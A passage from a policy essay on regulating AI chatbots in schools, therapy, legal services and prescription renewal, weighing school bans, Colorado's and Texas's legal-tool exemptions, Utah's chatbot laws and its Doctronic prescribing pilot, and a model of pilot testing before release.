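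Marcus may still have a chatbot, though, since free ones run on any smartphone. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited by Stanford SCALE, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. But the chatbot on his phone is the kind that will do his homework for him. The most worrying American evidence, the drop on problems that students could paste into a chatbot, comes from unsupervised work. The best argument against a blanket school ban is that it would stop the teacher-led use that raised scores in Sierra Leone but not the unsupervised use that seems to lower them.

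How much Marcus would lose from a ban depends on what his school would have offered. If it was Khanmigo, the Tennessee results suggest he would lose almost nothing, so long as he could keep the practice software. He might not have used the AI much anyway. In a June 2026 Stanford study described by LA School Report, pupils were supposed to spend an hour a week on a tutoring programme, but they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. Pupils in a school like those in Port Loko would lose far more from a ban, but on the trial's figures the strongest pupils would lose the most.

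There is little evidence on pupils who have nobody to help them at home; researchers more often record parents' education and income. In Benin City the better-off pupils gained more, and Oreopoulos and Low note that families with more advantages are more likely to use optional learning resources. Pupils like Marcus may therefore lose less from a ban than its critics expect, and a ban might even protect some of them. At the University of Maryland, researchers added an AI tutor to the courses of 15 of 30 instructors. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in sections of the same course, and the losses were larger among students whose parents hadn't been to university, according to *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. Those students were undergraduates, and no one has run a similar trial with the children the new bans cover.

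No one has yet measured the effect of banning AI in schools. None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tests a ban, and the two big-city bans are about three months old. Older pupils under New York's ban take state tests each spring. Researchers could compare the change in the city's scores between 2026 and 2027 with the change in similar districts that have no ban, and report the results separately for pupils with weak teachers and pupils with no computer at home. They would also need to know how much pupils used AI in class before September, and what for. If pupils used it for only two minutes a week, the ban could hardly have changed their scores.

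## Writing rules that depend on the alternative

The bans on therapy apps and classroom chatbots apply to everyone in a state or district, whether or not they have a therapist or a good teacher. A fourth view is that rules should be lighter where people's actual alternatives are worse, and that regulators should test the rules on a small scale and revise them as results come in. Colorado and Utah have each tried parts of this approach, and Texas has had a simpler exemption for legal software for about 25 years.

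### Four designs

A state could relax its rule only where there is a shortage, for example by allowing therapy apps only in counties on the federal map of shortage areas. Carol would keep her app, but a widow in Chicago who can't afford any of the city's therapists could lose hers, because the map mainly reflects how many professionals an area has. The company would also have to check where each user lives. Or the state could relax the rule for tasks that nobody else does, such as answering messages at three in the morning. This needs no map, and an app that works only when clinics are closed is less likely to replace a therapist.

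A state could also restrict particular functions and leave the rest of a subject open. Chatbots might discuss grief and sleep, but not set drug doses or advise on child custody, and they might have to hand over anyone who mentions suicide to a person. A regulator can more easily judge how harmful a wrong dose is than whether a user has a doctor. But a handover helps only if somebody answers, and helplines can be as overloaded as NEDA's was. A strict handover rule might therefore leave the people in most danger with no one to talk to.

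A third design exempts the company only if it reports what happens to users, and the exemption lapses on a set date unless the regulator renews it.

The last design pairs a restriction with money for the human service. In the worked model, the state could make up for a ban in Carol's county by finding good therapists for 1,560 people who now have no help. If a therapist can treat 60 people a year (an invented figure), the state would need to pay for 26 more therapists and persuade them to move there.

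Money alone may not be enough in law either. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a guide for legal regulators, estimates that American lawyers would each have to do over 900 hours of unpaid work a year, up from about 30, to give every household with a legal need some help. It calls for regulators to loosen enforcement against AI tools and for governments to invest in legal aid at the same time.

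### Legal software in Texas and Colorado

In the late 1990s Parsons Technology, which sold software with legal forms and instructions, was accused of unauthorized practice of law in Texas. A district court ruled against the company, but while its appeal was pending, the legislature exempted software from the definition of unauthorized practice, provided the product carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer. ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* describes a proposal by Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer, for other states to do the same. They could also require a notice that what users type isn't confidential. A draft report by the New York City Bar proposes a similar exemption, according to the *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform.

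The Texas exemption is easy to follow, and a developer can rely on it for years. But a developer can meet the exemption's one condition with a sentence on the screen, however bad the software is. The exemption applies equally to a tenant who wants her deposit back and a father who might lose custody of his children. It also gives the state no information about how either fared.

Colorado considered changing its definition of legal practice but chose a quicker approach. In September 2025 the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's rules on unauthorized practice, announced that it would generally not prosecute companies whose legal tools meet certain conditions. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* lists these conditions. A lawyer must supervise the tool or check its quality. The company must make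 clear that it isn't a lawyer and explain how it handles private information, and users must acknowledge the limits of the service. The office must have no evidence that the company has misled or harmed consumers. According to the Utah committee's minutes, the tool also may not act as anyone's representative, and the company must take reasonable steps to reduce errors.

The policy excludes matters involving incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custody decisions, so it also restricts functions. Jessica Yates, who heads the office, told ABA Journal that the policy is for people who represent themselves, for instance in a dispute with a landlord or an insurer. Most of them would otherwise have no lawyer, but a company doesn't have to check whether this is true of its users.

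Requiring a lawyer to check a tool's quality is less demanding than the sign-off in the Illinois therapy law. The lawyer could presumably review the tool's design and a sample of its answers, so one lawyer could cover thousands of users. The lawyer would probably miss some bad answers that a review of every conversation would catch.

The policy lasts three years, until September 2028, and the office plans to evaluate it. It doesn't have the force of law, and a company can't use it as a defence if a customer sues. The office can withdraw it at any time. In a September 2026 document, the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel (2026) still warned that providers of such services could be practising law without authorization, though it said it weighs harm to consumers before it prosecutes.

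It is too early to say whether Coloradans are better off. Bednarz, who sat on the subcommittee that developed the policy, and her co-authors say that reforms of this kind seem to improve access but that evidence on results for consumers is limited. The state could learn more from its courts, which already record who defaults on a debt suit. If tools covered by the policy help, defaults should fall faster in Colorado than in similar states without such a policy.

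### A legal defence for Utah's mental health chatbots

Utah's HB 452 requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI and gives their makers a defence in lawsuits over alleged harm. National Law Review's *Two New AI Laws, Two Different Directions (For Now)* (2025) explains that a company qualifies if it writes down what the chatbot is for and what it can't do, involves therapists in developing the review process, and monitors the product in line with good clinical practice. It must also test the chatbot to ensure that users face no greater risk than they would with a therapist. About ten other requirements apply.

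Advocates of a single standard would choose the comparison with a therapist. A chatbot much safer than Carol's nights alone, but somewhat riskier than a good therapist, would fail that comparison. But the law doesn't ban a chatbot that fails, so the company can still sell it if it accepts the risk of a lawsuit. Utah therefore keeps a high standard without cutting off everyone who can't get a therapist. The tests may be too expensive for small developers, in which case the defence would mostly protect large companies.

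### Renewing prescriptions by chatbot

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular rules for a company for a limited time, monitor it and report the results. Such a pilot is often called a sandbox. In January 2026 the office made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company followed the contract, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Federal law also reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

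A patient confirms her identity online, and the chatbot looks up her prescription in a national pharmacy database. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the AI proves safe, doctors review renewals soon after the pharmacy receives them, and in the last phase they check only a random sample. Fortune (2026) reported that the sample would be 10%.

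TechTarget reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of the pilot's cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Before the pilot had results, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, although that figure may measure something different.

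Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 720, and a doctor would disagree with about 65 of those. If doctors checked only a tenth of renewals, they would see six or seven of the 65. Most of these disagreements may not matter much. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that the worst disagreement so far carried a "minor-to-moderate risk".

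The same update said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the office planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. A doctor's agreement doesn't show whether patients would otherwise have run out of their medicine. To find that out, the office would have to compare them with similar patients who didn't have the service.

### What Utah compared the chatbot with

Critics wanted the AI to have each patient's full medical record before it renewed a prescription. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered by looking at how patients get renewals now. Suppose Carol lives in Utah, takes a pill for high blood pressure, and has a doctor who just retired. Another doctor at a busy clinic might approve her request from a queue with little review. A pharmacist could give her a 30-day emergency supply based on the pharmacy's own records.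 Requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that these options don't always meet.

The office acknowledged weaknesses in its comparison. A pharmacist talks to Carol face to face and may remember her. Old test results are also most useful in long-term illness, because a dose that suited her last year may be too strong if her kidneys have since got worse. But an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot might help most.

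The office therefore recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or book a free call with a doctor, and record the reason if they refused. It also proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office is trying to fit the rules to both the drug and what patients would otherwise have.

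In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Public Citizen (2026), the group that had criticised the AZT trials, supported them. The state refused, saying that a doctor still checked every renewal. It also said it had consulted doctors before the launch, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

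### Test first, then release or withdraw

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a regulator might want a pilot even if companies had to pay for all the harm they cause. In their model, a developer has a product that may harm people who don't use it. The developer can release it to everyone or pilot it with a limited group first, and a larger pilot is more likely to reveal any harm. After the pilot, the product either goes to everyone or comes off the market. The developer bears little of the harm and expects less of it than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

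In an invented example, a million people would each pay $10 a year for an app, exactly what it is worth to them. The app either does no harm or does $40 of harm per user to other people. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so the expected harm is $20 per user, while the developer puts the chance of harm at only 10%. The chance that a one-year test reveals the truth is the square root of the share of people who take part, so it is 25% with 62,500 testers, 45% with 202,500 and 100% with the full million.

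| Policy | Users in the first year | Expected gain over two years, by the regulator's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for harm after it happens | 1,000,000 | −$5,000,000 |
| Tax equal to the harm the regulator expects | 202,500 | $225,000 |
| Limit on testers, then release or withdrawal | 62,500 | $625,000 |

If the developer has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects to pay $4 per user and earn $10, so it releases the app to everyone at once. A tax of $20 per user in the first year prevents this, but the developer is so confident of a good result that it still tests the app on more than three times the best number of people. A tax of $28 would reduce this developer's test to 62,500 people, but a developer that shared the regulator's doubts would then test on only about 19,000. The regulator can't set a separate tax for each, because an optimistic developer would pretend to be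 pessimistic to get the lower rate.

A limit of 62,500 testers works for both developers. Each tester earns the developer $10 and any harm falls on others, so either developer will use the whole allowance. The regulator then allows full release if the test shows the app is harmless, and withdraws the app if the test shows harm or reveals nothing.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that testing followed by approval is still the best policy when users themselves suffer harm they didn't foresee, which is closer to the worry about therapy apps. It also works when a company can't pay for all the damage it does, while charging the company after the harm deters less in that case. Doctronic's terms of service, for instance, capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees and denied any liability for malpractice. The Utah office proposed removing both limits for the pilot.

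The result depends on whose odds are right. If the developer's 10% were correct, immediate release would gain $15 million over two years and the small test only about $2.6 million. The approach also needs a regulator independent of the industry, and Guerreiro and colleagues name regulatory capture as a risk. Legal history gives reason to worry about capture. Bednarz and colleagues cite research on American auto clubs, which handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for their members, with no documented harm to consumers, until bar associations drove them out in the 1930s.

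In the model, every user gets the same benefit from the app, so the regulator has no reason to ask who has a therapist. It is easy to let the benefit vary. If the app is worth $25 to people with no other help, that exceeds the expected harm of $20, and the same regulator would release it to them immediately.

### Whether regulators can know enough

Regulators rarely know *a*, the share of users who would otherwise have human help, but a rough figure may be enough. The Utah office found national estimates of adults without a primary care provider that ranged from 9.7% to 25%. If a regulator's estimates of *a* were that far apart, choosing the wrong one would change the strictness in the worked model by 0.19 and lose about 0.15 points per person. Each company in a pilot could also ask new users what they would have done without its service, which would cost very little.

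The AI's worth to someone without help, *b*, is harder to measure because it requires a comparison group. If a pilot has limited places, the state can assign them by lottery, as the World Bank's team did in Benin City, and follow the people who lose as the comparison group. Utah lets patients choose for themselves, and acknowledges in its memorandum that this makes the results harder to interpret.

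A pilot also has to be large enough to detect rare harm, and the therapy chatbot trials were too small for that. A state would need about 3,000 renewals with no serious harm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

### Underserved markets and temporary rules

Companies have a reason to describe every market as underserved. In *Scaling Justice* (2025), Markovich, the head of the Justice Technology Association, writes that 92% of low-income people get no legal help or not enough. The Legal Services Corporation's figure is that they get no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial legal problems. These figures differ because someone with three problems may get help with one. Markovich also thinks regulators should have to show with data that legal technology causes harm before they restrict it. That would put the burden of proof on regulators, who have less access to the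 companies' records than the companies do.

Health companies can do the same with deaths. Both Doctronic and the Utah office cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. But in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder said that only about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, and the 30% includes people who can't afford the drug. A regulator could protect itself by using shortage figures from an outside agency and counting how many of a company's users had no other help.

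Temporary exemptions also tend to grow. The Utah Department of Commerce justified a second agreement, with Legion Health, partly by citing shortages of mental health providers in most Utah counties. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots and two health systems that had signed on by October 2026. Doctronic's first 12 months end in January 2027. By then patients will depend on the service, and the state will find it harder to end the exemption.

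With a firm end date, patients could lose a service that works while officials wait for a report. The agreement could set targets in advance, such as a maximum rate of serious errors and a minimum fall in missed doses, and an outside evaluator could decide whether the company met them. The company would also have to keep serving existing patients until they found another source of care. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a test is worth running only if the regulator can still withdraw the product afterwards, which may no longer be possible if clinics lay off their renewal staff during the pilot.

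### Many rules or one

A rule that varies with local conditions is hard to follow. Bednarz and colleagues concede that a different policy in each state could make already inconsistent rules more confusing, and suggest that states adopt a common core of conditions. Other states may become more restrictive. According to the Utah committee's minutes, proposed New York legislation on AI professional advice could shut down Roxanne, a chatbot for tenants who need repairs, and Depositron, a tool for recovering security deposits.

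Different rules can also entrench inequality. Bednarz and colleagues warn of a system in which richer people get sophisticated legal tools and poorer people get untested ones. A state that relaxed its rules in poor counties without checking quality would make this more likely. Colorado avoids part of the problem because its conditions depend on the type of case and are the same for every user.

Perhaps a regulator who knows little should choose one simple rule, as Ng argued for first-best rules. In the worked model, separate rules for Carol's county and the suburb gain 0.25 points per person more than one rule for both. Applying either place's rule to the other loses 1 point per person compared with using the right rule. Separate rules therefore do better as long as the regulator sorts more than three in four places correctly.

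That standard can probably be met for counties, where therapists can be counted. It is much harder to meet for individuals, because a woman in a well-served suburb may be unable to afford a therapist while her neighbour sees one every week. For individuals, one rule that limits what the chatbot may do, such as a ban on changing drug doses, is easier to enforce than a rule about who may use it.
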